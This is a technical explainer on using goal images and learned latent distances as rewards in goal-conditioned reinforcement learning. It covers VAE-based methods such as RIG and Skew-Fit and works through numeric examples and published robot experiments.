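# Image goals and distances in learned latent spaces for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

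## How a goal image becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the standard setting, each task needs its own reward function. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives the desired outcome as an input, and a single agent should be able to bring about many different outcomes. A goal image is a picture of the desired outcome.

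A goal image is easy to make because it requires only a camera. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a standard task for robots in homes and similar places, compares images with other ways of stating a goal, including object coordinates, sentences and logical conditions such as "the plate is on the table". Coordinates can be subtracted to measure how far there is still to go. Images don't come with such a measure, so a system that uses them needs a way to turn the current camera view and the goal image into a single number.

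To set a goal for a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table, a person can put the puck in the far left corner, photograph the table, move the puck back to the middle and give the robot the photograph. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a real arm on this kind of pushing task with camera images as its only input.

### From picture to number

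Let s be the current camera view and g the goal image. An encoder e is a learned function, usually a neural network, that turns an image into a vector or a set of vectors, called the image's latent. The latent space is the space of all latents. Latents are much smaller than images. For example, the encoder trained for robot planning in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into a latent of 192 numbers.

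The reward is the distance between the two latents with a minus sign in front:

r = −||e(s) − e(g)||

The reward is zero when the latents of the current view and the goal image coincide, and it falls as they move apart. A goal-conditioned policy takes in the current view and the goal and outputs an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, with later rewards discounted, and its expected value is an average over the goals the agent might face.

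The formula has no term for the puck. A feature of the scene affects the reward only as much as it shifts the latent. If the encoder leaves the puck out of the latent, the robot can get a perfect reward with the puck still in the middle of the table.

### Three distances

The double bars stand for a distance, and three are in common use. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the coordinates. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it depends on their directions and ignores their lengths. Suppose that latents had only two coordinates and that the goal latent were (4, 4):

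| State | Latent | Euclidean | L1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 4.24 | 6 | 0 |
| B | (9, 4) | 5 | 5 | 0.07 |

A is closer to the goal by Euclidean distance, but B is closer by L1 distance. Euclidean distance penalises one large difference more heavily than several small ones with the same total, which makes B the farther of the two. The cosine distance between A and the goal is zero because (1, 1) and (4, 4) point the same way, although the two latents differ. The choice of distance is therefore part of the definition of the task.

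The measure used to compare a state with the goal varies. Maes and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance, which ranks states in the same order as Euclidean distance. Meta's V-JEPA 2 uses L1 distance, according to *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026). LEXA, an agent introduced in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), can use cosine similarity as its reward.

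### Learning from the distance

An untrained policy rarely reaches its goal. If the reward only marks success or failure, the agent may see only failures and learn nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) offers a remedy and illustrates it with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same movement would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

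In the puck example, suppose the robot tried to move the puck to the far left corner, but it ended up near the right edge. The algorithm stores each step of the attempt (view, action, next view, goal, reward) in memory. It then stores a copy of each step with the attempt's final view as the goal and recomputes the reward. The copy is an example of successfully moving the puck to the right edge. It is valid training data because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the puck slides. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen for that goal.

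Andrychowicz and colleagues tested hindsight relabelling on a toy problem in which the agent flips one bit of a string at a time and receives a reward of −1 at each step until the string matches a target. A deep Q-network, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes hindsight replay as the most common form of goal relabelling and lists its two assumptions: the reward is binary, and a known function maps each state to the one goal it achieves. Goal images satisfy the second assumption automatically, because the camera image of a state can serve as the goal achieved there. The reward also doesn't need to be binary, because it can be based on the latent distance between any camera image and any goal image.

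A graded reward can work less well than a binary one, though. In simulated pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results from a binary reward than from shaped rewards, which give credit for partial progress. They suggest that shaped rewards are often a compromise on the real goal, which is success. The same objection applies to a latent distance, which also includes any errors the encoder makes. Their agent avoided encoder errors because it had access to the objects' true positions.

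### Planning with the distance

The same distance can also guide a search, with no policy at all. This requires a world model, a learned model that predicts how latents change under actions. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the latent at the end of it, and the planner scores that last latent against the goal. The score is the terminal cost. In the system of Maes and colleagues it is

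C = ||ẑ_H − z_g||²

where ẑ_H is the predicted latent after H steps and z_g is the latent of the goal image.

To find a cheap sequence, many systems use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which needs no gradients:

1. Sample a batch of action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its terminal cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few, known as the elites.
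4. Set the mean and spread of the Gaussian to those of the elites, and sample again.

The mean of the distribution after the last round is the plan. Maes and colleagues sample 300 sequences per round and keep 30. They run 10 rounds on most tasks and 30 on a block-pushing task, where each plan therefore requires imagining 9,000 sequences. Each plan covers 25 actions. The robot carries out all of them, looks again and replans. An earlier system, described in *Visual Foresight* (2018), carries out only the first action before replanning. Replanning more often takes more computation but limits the effect of a bad prediction.

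CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and the search can settle in a poor local minimum when the cost has several. It uses the cost only to rank candidates, so doubling or squaring every distance would leave the elites unchanged, but swapping the order of two candidates can change the plan. A policy learner adds up rewards, so their sizes matter too.

### Why raw pixels make a poor distance

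The encoder is needed because the difference between raw images is not a usable distance. To see why, suppose the puck is a 4-by-4-pixel black square on a white table, with white counted as 0 and black as 1. The squared pixel error between a view and the goal image is then the number of pixels that differ.

A puck 1 pixel to the side of its position in the goal image produces an error of 8, because 4 pixels that should be black are white and 4 that should be white are black. At 2 pixels the error is 16. At 4 pixels, the puck's width, it is 32, and at 40 pixels it is still 32. When the puck is within its width of the goal position, the agent can use the error to tell which way to push. Beyond that the error is flat, so a push that brings the puck most of the way to the goal position earns the same reward as a push in the wrong direction.

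*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019) shows this pattern in a simulation where an agent steers a ball around a wall. The agent reached the goal after four seconds. The pixel distance fluctuated around one level until the ball was close, and it never fell to zero even at the goal because no two views matched exactly.

The arm makes matters worse. If it covers 400 pixels and is entirely out of its pictured place, it contributes up to 800 to the error, against at most 32 for the puck. The robot can then remove most of the error by matching the arm's pose in the photograph and leaving the puck alone. *Visual Foresight* reports this as a common failure, in which the arm and its shadows dominate the cost and the planner disregards smaller objects. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measured the pixel error along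 the camera images of a feasible route to the goal. The error did not fall as the robot advanced, and much of it was in the part of the image where the robot was. A cost computed without the robot's pixels did fall along the same images.

Pixel distance also has trouble with tasks that have several stages. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) still uses it as one part of its cost, and reports that it works well for tasks like pressing a button. When the robot has to carry an object from A to B, however, the pixel cost usually sends the arm straight to B without the object.

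Latent distance can work better than pixel error as a reward. On the real-robot pushing task, Nair and colleagues' method left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used raw pixels as input and pixel error as its reward. Because the two methods also differ in the policy's input, the whole improvement can't be attributed to the latent distance alone.

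### Too much and too little in one picture

Even a perfect method of comparing images would be limited by the goal image, which fixes many details that the person who took it does not care about. *RoboCat* (2023), a paper on a general-purpose agent for robot arms, mentions lighting and the positions of distractors, which are visible things that change but don't matter to the task. The most persistent example is the pose of the arm. Hu and colleagues point out that planners of this type usually need a goal image with the robot in a plausible finishing pose, which makes the image awkward to take and ties it to one model of robot.

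A related problem is that a goal image shows only one way to succeed, and a distance to a single point counts every departure from that point as an error. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, use the example of a fork that belongs to the right of a plate. If the whole place setting ends up 10 cm further along the table, the task is done, but the view no longer matches the goal image. Xie and colleagues expected latent distance to be better grounded than pixel distance, but argued that neither can express which differences are irrelevant.

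A still image also does not show some information, such as velocity, and Florensa and colleagues saw their agents swing back and forth around the goal. This swinging accounted for most of the remaining error with their simulated arm. They proposed using several consecutive frames as input.

A goal image also leaves out force. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) had a robot hand grip a rigid object with a thumb force of 0.7, 1.4 or 2.0 newtons, and the grasps looked much alike. The difference matters for an egg, for which they chose 0.12 newtons per finger as a grip that lets it slip and 1.0 newtons as one that breaks it. They draw the desired force into the goal image as arrows at the fingertips.

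The third gap concerns hidden objects. Batra and colleagues note that a goal image does not show where objects out of view should go, and that it is a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another. For example, a photograph of a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the spoons are in it.

### When a smaller distance means progress

Task progress is how much closer the true state has moved to the intended outcome. For the puck, this is measured in centimetres on the table. Both the policy learner and the planner assume that a smaller latent distance means task progress. The central question is for which encoders, distances and parts of the task this assumption holds.

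One way to test it is to take a set of states, rank them by true distance and by latent distance, and compare the rankings. Spearman correlation puts a number on the agreement, from −1 for reversed rankings through 0 for no relation to +1 for identical ones. With n states and no ties it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here are four puck positions and two invented encoders:

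| Puck to goal | Latent distance, encoder 1 | Latent distance, encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 cm | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 cm | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 cm | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Encoder 1 swaps the two farthest positions, so D is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Encoder 2 ranks the farthest position as second closest, so D is 8 and the correlation is 0.2. Both encoders rank the closest position first, so a test that only uses positions near the goal could miss the difference between them.

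You et al. examined the encoder of Maes et al. on a simple task in which a dot has to pass through a doorway into another room. They measured true distance along the shortest walkable path, since a straight line could run through the wall. For one of the goals they mapped, the correlation between latent distance and true distance was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over all positions in the two rooms.

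## Rewards and imagined goals from one autoencoder (RIG)

The real-robot pushing result above came from reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2018. RIG trains an encoder on the robot's camera images and uses distance in the resulting latent space as the reward. It also draws practice goals, which the agent sets itself during training, from the same space.

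Later methods have overtaken RIG's 2018 results with pucks on a table. Its design matters more, because many later methods keep parts of it. *GoalLadder* (2025) still uses the same kind of reward, the negative Euclidean distance between latents, although a vision-language model helps choose the goal image. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025), which builds on RIG, calls it seminal.

### The autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder that is trained to rebuild the image from the latent. RIG uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the latent. During training, the decoder receives a random sample from this distribution, so it learns to rebuild the image from a noisy latent.

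For a camera view s, training maximises

E[log p(s|z)] − β · KL(q(z|s) || p(z))

Here q(z|s) is the encoder's distribution, z is a sample from it, and p(s|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the original image. The prior p(z) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The first term favors accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and β sets its weight. With β = 1 this is a standard VAE, and with other values it is usually called a β-VAE. Nair and colleagues used β = 5 and found that values between about 1 and 10 worked.

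The KL term for one coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). It is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the coordinate carries no information. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.1, the term is 2.31. At β = 5, using the coordinate this way improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than about 11.5. Encoding a small object may not raise it that much, because the object covers few pixels.

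The noise also affects where images end up in the latent space. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) point out that when the latent distributions of two images overlap, the decoder will sometimes confuse them, and that this harms reconstruction least if the images look alike. Training therefore tends to place similar images close together. They showed this with images of a blurry blob in different positions. A β-VAE with β = 150 encoded the position in two coordinates, and small steps along either one moved the blob slightly. A standard VAE spread the position over four coordinates, and in places a small step made the blob jump.

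This may explain how latent distance can work where pixel error fails. Pixel error levels off once the puck no longer overlaps its goal position, but every puck position overlaps its immediate neighbours. If the encoder keeps neighbours together, it may lay out the positions in order, and latent distance can then keep growing with the puck's distance from the goal. The objective doesn't guarantee this, and it doesn't refer to actions. In *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) object that such metrics capture only visual similarity, while control requires distances that account for the dynamics.

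### The algorithm

RIG trains a policy together with a Q-function, which estimates the return that will follow from an action, given the current state and the goal. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Collect images.** The robot acts at random and stores what the camera sees. Nair and colleagues used 100 images for simulated reaching and 10,000 for their other simulated tasks.
2. **Train the β-VAE on these images.** From here on, the latent e(s) of an image is the encoder's mean μ(s), without noise.
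3. **Fit a prior.** The actual latents never match the standard Gaussian exactly, so the algorithm fits a new Gaussian to them, with one mean and one variance per coordinate.
4. **Imagine a goal.** The algorithm draws a goal latent z_g from the fitted Gaussian.
5. **Act.** The policy receives e(s) and z_g and outputs an action. The algorithm adds noise to the action for exploration and stores the step. It also stores copies of the step with later views from the same attempt as goals, as in hindsight experience replay.
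6. **Relabel and learn.** The algorithm draws stored steps from memory and, half of the time, replaces the goal with a new draw from the fitted Gaussian. It computes the reward from the next view s′ as −||e(s′) − z_g|| and updates the Q-function and the policy.
7. **Fine-tune the β-VAE** every few attempts on a mixture of old and new images, since a better policy reaches places that random actions did not.

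Steps 4 to 7 repeat. At test time a person supplies a goal image, and the encoder turns it into z_g.

Drawing replacement goals from a Gaussian requires no images, so the algorithm can pair one stored step with any number of goals. Hindsight relabelling alone can use only outcomes from the same attempt as goals. In simulated pushing, relabelling with goals from either source worked much better than no relabelling, and an equal mixture of the two worked best by a wide margin.

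Nair and colleagues also tried a version of the mixture on simulated robot tasks, using the true positions instead of an autoencoder's output. With graded rewards, hindsight relabelling alone often failed, which fits the earlier finding of Andrychowicz and colleagues that binary rewards worked better. Graded rewards worked reasonably well with the mixture, although binary rewards still gave the best results. This suggests that the choice of relabelled goals caused part of the trouble with graded rewards.

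### Three jobs for one latent space

RIG uses its latent space as the policy's input, the source of practice goals and the basis of the reward. This design needs no labels or measurements beyond the robot's camera images, but one encoding error can affect all three uses. If the latents leave out the puck, the policy has no information about where the puck is, the imagined goals don't specify where it should go, and the reward stays the same when it moves.

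The three jobs also have different requirements. A policy network can learn to amplify a coordinate that varies only slightly, but Euclidean distance uses each coordinate at its existing scale. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) found that coordinates a VAE had almost stopped using still gave small improvements on classification tasks after rescaling. A latent can therefore contain information that the policy could use but that hardly changes the reward.

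The fitted Gaussian treats the latent coordinates as independent, so a goal sampled from it can combine values that never occur together in a real scene. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) adds that RIG assumes every state in its data is reachable at any time. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) gives objects floating in mid-air or passing through solid surfaces as examples of impossible goals. Its method builds physical constraints into the VAE and filters the imagined goals for plausibility. In simulated pushing, this method ended at a distance of about 0.04 from the goal, against 0.11 for RIG. Changing the VAE also changed the encoder, so better goals may not account for the whole improvement.

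Imagined goals also tend to resemble what the robot has already seen. This limits exploration, which *Imagine Beyond!* describes as RIG's main drawback. Skew-Fit, a follow-up method, addresses this by changing how goals are sampled.

### From likelihood to distance

Nair and colleagues first considered the Mahalanobis distance rather than the Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance weights each coordinate by how precisely the encoder specifies it, and it has a probabilistic interpretation.

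For a view s, the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i in each coordinate i. The log-probability density it gives to the goal latent is

log q(z_g|s) = −½ Σ (z_g,i − μ_i)² / σ_i² − ½ Σ log(2πσ_i²)

The first sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance between e(s) and z_g, with the weight matrix A set to the encoder's precision matrix, which has 1/σ_i² on its diagonal. Rearranging gives

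||e(s) − z_g||²_A = −2 log q(z_g|s) − Σ log(2πσ_i²)

If the standard deviations were the same for every view, the last term would be constant, and reducing the distance would be the same as making the goal latent more probable given the current view. A VAE encoder outputs separate standard deviations for each image, so the equivalence is only approximate. This interpretation doesn't apply to an ordinary autoencoder, because its encoder doesn't output a distribution.

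Euclidean distance replaces A with the identity matrix, which gives all coordinates equal weight. It no longer corresponds exactly to the encoder's probabilities, but it is still smallest when the two latents are equal.

### Why small variances inflate the reward

In the experiments, Euclidean distance clearly outperformed the Mahalanobis version. Nair and colleagues suspected that small encoder variances had produced extremely large rewards. The table shows the effect for a view that differs from the goal by 1 in a single coordinate and matches it in all others:

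| Encoder's σ | Euclidean reward | Mahalanobis reward | Distance term in log q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | −1 | −3.3 | −5.6 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −10 | −50 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −100 | −5,000 |

Small values of σ are normal in the coordinates a VAE uses. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) describes how VAEs typically split their coordinates into unused ones, with a variance of about 1, and used ones, with a variance far below 1. *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki, 2020) reports that the variance almost always falls below 0.1 once a coordinate carries more than 1.2 nats of information, roughly enough to tell three positions apart. Telling 100 positions apart takes 4.6 nats, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.01. The Mahalanobis penalty therefore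 grows as the encoder locates the puck more precisely.

Multiplying every reward by a small constant would easily fix their size. The changes in σ from view to view are a harder problem. Suppose the gap to the goal is 1.0 in a view where σ is 0.2, which gives a reward of −5. The robot then moves closer and reduces the gap to 0.8, but σ in the new view is 0.1, so the reward drops to −8 even though the robot made progress. Nair and colleagues did not test which of these effects hurt performance.

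The theory of VAEs suggests a further reason. Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a decoder that turns two coordinates x and y into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared effect of x on the output is 16 + 9 + 25 = 50, and that of y is 3. Because x has the larger effect, training gives it less noise than y, with variances in the ratio 3 to 50. Mahalanobis distance therefore counts a difference in x about four times as heavily as an equal difference in y.

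Nakagawa and colleagues prove more generally that, for small steps, dividing by σ recovers distance in image space, up to a constant that depends on β. In a robot scene, the arm changes many more pixels than the puck. If the arm and puck have separate latent coordinates, the Mahalanobis reward, unlike Euclidean distance, gives the arm's coordinates more weight, which brings back part of the problem with pixel error.

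### Tests in simulation

The simulated tasks used a seven-jointed Sawyer robot arm and included reaching a position, pushing one or two pucks, opening a door, and picking up a small ball. For each test, Nair and colleagues put the scene into the goal configuration, took a picture, and gave it to the agent. They scored the result by the true distance of the arm and objects from their goals, which RIG never used in training.

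The main comparisons differed in what the policy received and how it was rewarded:

| Method | Policy input | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RIG | β-VAE latents | Latent distance |
| Ordinary autoencoder | Autoencoder latents | Latent distance |
| Pixel baseline | Images | Pixel error |
| Oracle | True positions | True distance |

RIG did much better than the ordinary autoencoder and the pixel baseline, and on the hardest tasks only RIG and the oracle found workable solutions. Nair and colleagues had to adapt the earlier methods because none could reach arbitrary goal images without a reward based on the true state. They gave these methods an advantage by using real images from the same distribution as the test goals for practice. But an ordinary autoencoder has no prior from which to draw extra goals for relabelling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the VAE's latent distance.

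With two pucks, RIG beat the oracle. Nair and colleagues think this is because the oracle's reward had local optima, where any small change makes the reward worse even though the task is unfinished. So even a distance measured in the true state can be a poor guide for learning.

The comparison of reward types is better controlled because it changed only the reward. In simulated pushing, Euclidean latent distance led to faster learning than pixel error. Across reaching and both pushing tasks, it matched or beat the alternatives. This is the best evidence in the paper that the latent distance itself helps. However, an imagined goal has no photograph, so the pixel reward compared the camera view with the decoder's reconstruction of the goal, and any error in the reconstruction put the pixel reward at a disadvantage.

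### Tests on a real robot

On a real Sawyer arm, RIG learned to reach positions from about 10,000 samples, or roughly an hour of interaction, and almost matched the oracle. Pushing a puck took about 25,000 samples. Nair and colleagues then ran 15 test attempts per method and measured by hand how far the puck was from its goal. The mean error was 4.5 cm for RIG (standard deviation 2.5 cm) and 14.9 cm for the pixel baseline (standard deviation 5.4 cm).

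These measurements do not depend on the encoder, so they are the strongest evidence that RIG made real progress on the task. However, they were made only with a fixed camera, a plain scene and few objects. The goal images came from the same scene and viewpoint as the training images, so almost every difference between a view and its goal came from the position of the arm or a puck. Under these conditions, visual similarity tracks task progress unusually closely. The experiments did not test how the distance would change if the camera moved, the light changed or someone walked past in the background.

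In one test that did vary the scene, the agent trained with two pucks, then faced zero, one or two and performed as well as before, but it had already seen these pucks in training. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) reused RIG's autoencoder and reward for tasks given as verbal instructions, again with a static camera and one or two pucks.

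In the robot pushing experiment, Nair and colleagues had no access to the puck's true position during training, so their learning curve shows the latent-distance reward. This reward improves steadily, but it could also improve if the encoder ignored the puck and the arm merely learned to match its pose in the goal image. The puck distances measured by hand rule this out for the final policy, but they don't show how closely the latent distance tracked the puck's true distance from its goal during training.

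An anonymous NIPS 2018 reviewer asked for a figure showing the correlation between the latent reward and the oracle's reward, but the version published at the conference does not include one. Even a good match along successful attempts would not have shown that the latent reward is reliable for choosing actions. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that latent distance can fall along a demonstration and still fail to rank the expert's next few actions above random ones.

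## Choosing which goals to practise (Skew-Fit)

An agent that takes its practice goals from past experience tends to stay near its starting state. For example, a robot arm moving randomly in front of a closed door rarely pulls it open, so nearly every stored image shows the door closed. An autoencoder trained on these images will almost always imagine goals with a closed door too. The policy then practises moving the arm around in front of the door, which adds more images of the same kind. Picking goals uniformly from the stored images doesn't help, because each state appears there in proportion to how often the agent visited it.

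Skew-Fit (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) gives rare images more weight. It can be added to RIG with almost no change to RIG's policy or reward. Other systems, such as LEXA, train a separate policy to explore.

### The coverage objective

Let G be the goal the agent sets itself and S the state in which the attempt ends. Skew-Fit aims to maximise the mutual information between them:

I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S)

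H stands for entropy, which is −Σ p log p for a discrete distribution and is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. H(G) is therefore high when the goals cover all possibilities evenly. H(G|S) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the final state is known. It is zero if the agent always reaches its goal, because the final state then determines the goal.

Both terms are necessary. An agent whose only goal is its starting position can reach it every time, but H(G) is zero. If an agent sets varied goals and ignores them, H(G) is high, but H(G|S) is equally high, so the difference is zero.

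Ordinary goal-reaching practice reduces H(G|S). For any model q, the average of log q(G|S) is a lower bound on −H(G|S), so log q(G|S) can serve as the reward. Pong and colleagues use the β-VAE's encoder as q and fix its variance, so maximising log q minimises the squared Euclidean distance in latent space. The fixed variance also avoids the changes in σ that complicated RIG's Mahalanobis reward.

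Earlier methods had paid less attention to H(G). DISCERN, which Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, starts from the same mutual information. Its objective drops H(G) because this term depends on neither the policy nor the reward model. H(G) does depend on how the agent picks its goals, which DISCERN draws uniformly from a buffer of 1,024 past images. At each step, the current view has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a candidate for the buffer. In the "diverse" version, the algorithm picks a random image from the buffer and replaces it with the candidate if the candidate is farther from the rest of the buffer. Otherwise, it replaces the image with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

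Warde-Farley and colleagues found that the diverse rule greatly increased the range of states in the buffer, especially early in training. But the rule uses pixel distance, so a buffer with many arm poses can count as diverse even if a small puck never moves.

### Resampling rare images

Skew-Fit repeats four steps:

1. **Collect.** The policy pursues goals from the current goal distribution, and the algorithm stores the states it visits.
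2. **Weight.** Each stored state s receives the weight w(s) = q(s)^α, where q(s) is its density under the current generative model and α is a negative number.
3. **Resample.** The algorithm draws states from the store with probability proportional to their weights.
4. **Refit.** It trains the generative model on the resampled states.

The next goals come either from the new model or directly from the resampled states. In the version built on RIG, the generative model is the β-VAE itself, so resampling also changes which images the encoder learns from.

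Suppose the agent has seen three kinds of state 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the model's densities match these shares. The new share of each kind is its old share times its weight, rescaled so that the total is 100%:

| Share of stored states | Weight, α = −1 | New share | Weight, α = −0.5 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 33% | 1.05 | 70% |
| 9% | 11.1 | 33% | 3.3 | 22% |
| 1% | 100 | 33% | 10 | 7% |

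With α = 0, the shares don't change. With α = −1, they become equal after one round. With α = −0.5, they even out gradually and, if the agent reaches every goal it sets, are about 53%, 30% and 17% after the second round and 43%, 32% and 25% after the third.

The slower setting is useful because the densities are only estimates. Suppose the rarest kind makes up 1% of the states but the model estimates 0.1%. With α = −1, that kind makes up 83% of the resampled states, but with α = −0.5 it makes up only 20%. Early estimates are especially poor, so in the simulated arm tasks Pong and colleagues trained the autoencoder without reweighting for the first 5,000 steps.

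The Skew-Fit paper also tests the resampling separately from the robot's learning. It trains autoencoders on images from a random policy, most of which show a closed door, and evaluates them on images with evenly spread door angles. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 20,178.0 with ordinary training, 20,175.9 with Skew-Fit, and 20,175.4 for an autoencoder trained on images with evenly spread angles.

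### When the goals become uniform

Pong and colleagues proved that the goal distribution converges to the uniform distribution over all valid states, even though the algorithm doesn't know in advance which states are valid. If the model's density is exact, this holds for any α in [−1, 0). If the model is only approximate, a round of resampling still raises the entropy, provided the model's log-density correlates positively with the true one and α is close enough to 0.

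The proof also relies on several assumptions:

- The set of valid states has a finite volume, and each round collects unlimited samples.
- The policy has some chance of ending up in any valid state.
- The states it reaches are at least as varied as the goals it pursues.
- Small changes in the goal distribution lead to small changes in the states reached and in the refitted model.

The third assumption is hard to meet while the robot is still learning. If the robot can't open the door yet, the door stays closed even when the goals cover a wide range of angles. The theorem describes what happens to the goals once the policy is good enough to follow them, but gives no estimate of how long this takes.

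### The experiments of 2020

In the first experiment, the agent did not have to learn how to reach its goals. It could go almost exactly to its goal in an 11-by-11-unit world of four rooms, with a random error of about 0.06 units, so it could reach new rooms only by setting goals farther and farther away. The goals stayed mostly near the start with α = 0 but spread almost evenly over all four rooms with α = −1.

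In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to learn to walk to positions in a labyrinth. It received its true state instead of images, and its reward was based on true distance. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The alternatives included hindsight relabelling, DISCERN's goal buffer and a bonus for visiting new states. The experiment used α = −2.5, which is outside the range that the exact-density proof covers.

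Pong and colleagues then tested Skew-Fit and RIG with camera images on RIG's simulated tasks: opening a door, pushing a puck and picking up an object. They report that the original RIG had trained its autoencoder beforehand on images sampled uniformly from each environment. They removed this advantage, so both methods had to collect their own training images. RIG's imagined goals then showed a closed door, a puck that was often at its starting position and an object that never moved. Skew-Fit's goals varied the positions of the door, puck and object, and it ended clearly closer to the test goals in true distance. In pushing, reweighting roughly halved the final distance compared with α = 0. In the pickup task, only Skew-Fit picked up the object significantly more often as training went on.

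The last test used a real Sawyer arm and a real door, with no human guidance or task reward. RIG began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, the robot opened it occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half, with a final success rate of 95%. People judged success by whether the door had reached the goal image's angle in the final view, so the result doesn't depend on the latent distance, but it comes from only one door and one training run per method.

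In 2020, these results were strong evidence for choosing goals deliberately, but the scenes were visually simple. Apart from the arm, the object the robot was supposed to move was almost the only thing that could look unusual.

### Rare is not the same as useful

Skew-Fit estimates an image's density with the β-VAE, combining the probability of the latent under the prior with how well the decoder reconstructs the image. An image can therefore count as rare because the door is open or because the autoencoder reconstructs a reflection poorly, and Skew-Fit has no measure of whether a rare image matters.

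Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, tested this in a simulated three-room flat with a television. The agent could switch the television on, which showed a random picture from a set of 50,000, but it couldn't choose the picture. The test goals were 20 images of other objects, and the score measured how well the objects in the agent's final view matched those in the goal image, with 1 as a perfect match. Kovač and colleagues also tested a filter that groups images into clusters and favours clusters where performance is changing, whether for better or worse:

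| Goal selection | Television goals | Score | Television goals with filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 45% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.52 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 23% | 0.37 | 15% | 0.54 |
| Visit counts | 80% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.48 |

Without the filter, the agents also lost skills they had already learned. The filter works because practice doesn't make a random picture any easier to reproduce. However, the clusters depend on a pretrained object detector. The filter also measures performance with the latent reward, so if the encoder misses an object, the filter can fail to detect progress on it.

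Even when the convergence theorem holds, Skew-Fit can spend most of its practice on television pictures, because a uniform distribution over valid images gives each of them its own share of the probability. The full objective, I(S;G), does not reward adding these pictures to the goals if the picture in the goal has no influence on the picture the agent ends up with. In that case, including it raises H(G) and H(G|S) by the same amount and leaves I(S;G) unchanged. Skew-Fit still favours these pictures because it increases H(G) without accounting for H(G|S).

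The opposite failure occurs when the encoder gives two different states the same latent. Skew-Fit may still select the rarer state's image, because the decoder may reconstruct it poorly. But neither the policy's input nor the reward reflects the difference between the states, so the agent never deliberately seeks the rarer one. The same problem arises when RIG's latents omit a puck.

Resampling can make a rare state even rarer if its image is identical to that of a common state. Suppose the most common and rarest states in the example above look the same because they differ only in whether a closed drawer contains spoons. The model then treats them as one state with a 91% share. With α = −1, resampling reduces the rarest state's share from 1% to about 0.5%.

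### Adversarial weights in DRAG

*Imagine Beyond!* keeps the idea of retraining the autoencoder on neglected images but changes how they get their weights. Its method, DRAG, comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among data distributions close to the one it has. A second network, the weighter, assigns each image x a weight r(x). It aims to maximise the average of

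−r(x) log p(x) − λ r(x) log r(x)

where p(x) is the autoencoder's estimated density for the image and the weights must average 1. The first term rewards putting weight on images the autoencoder models badly. The second penalises uneven weights, more strongly if λ is large. The autoencoder then trains on the weighted images, and the two networks take turns.

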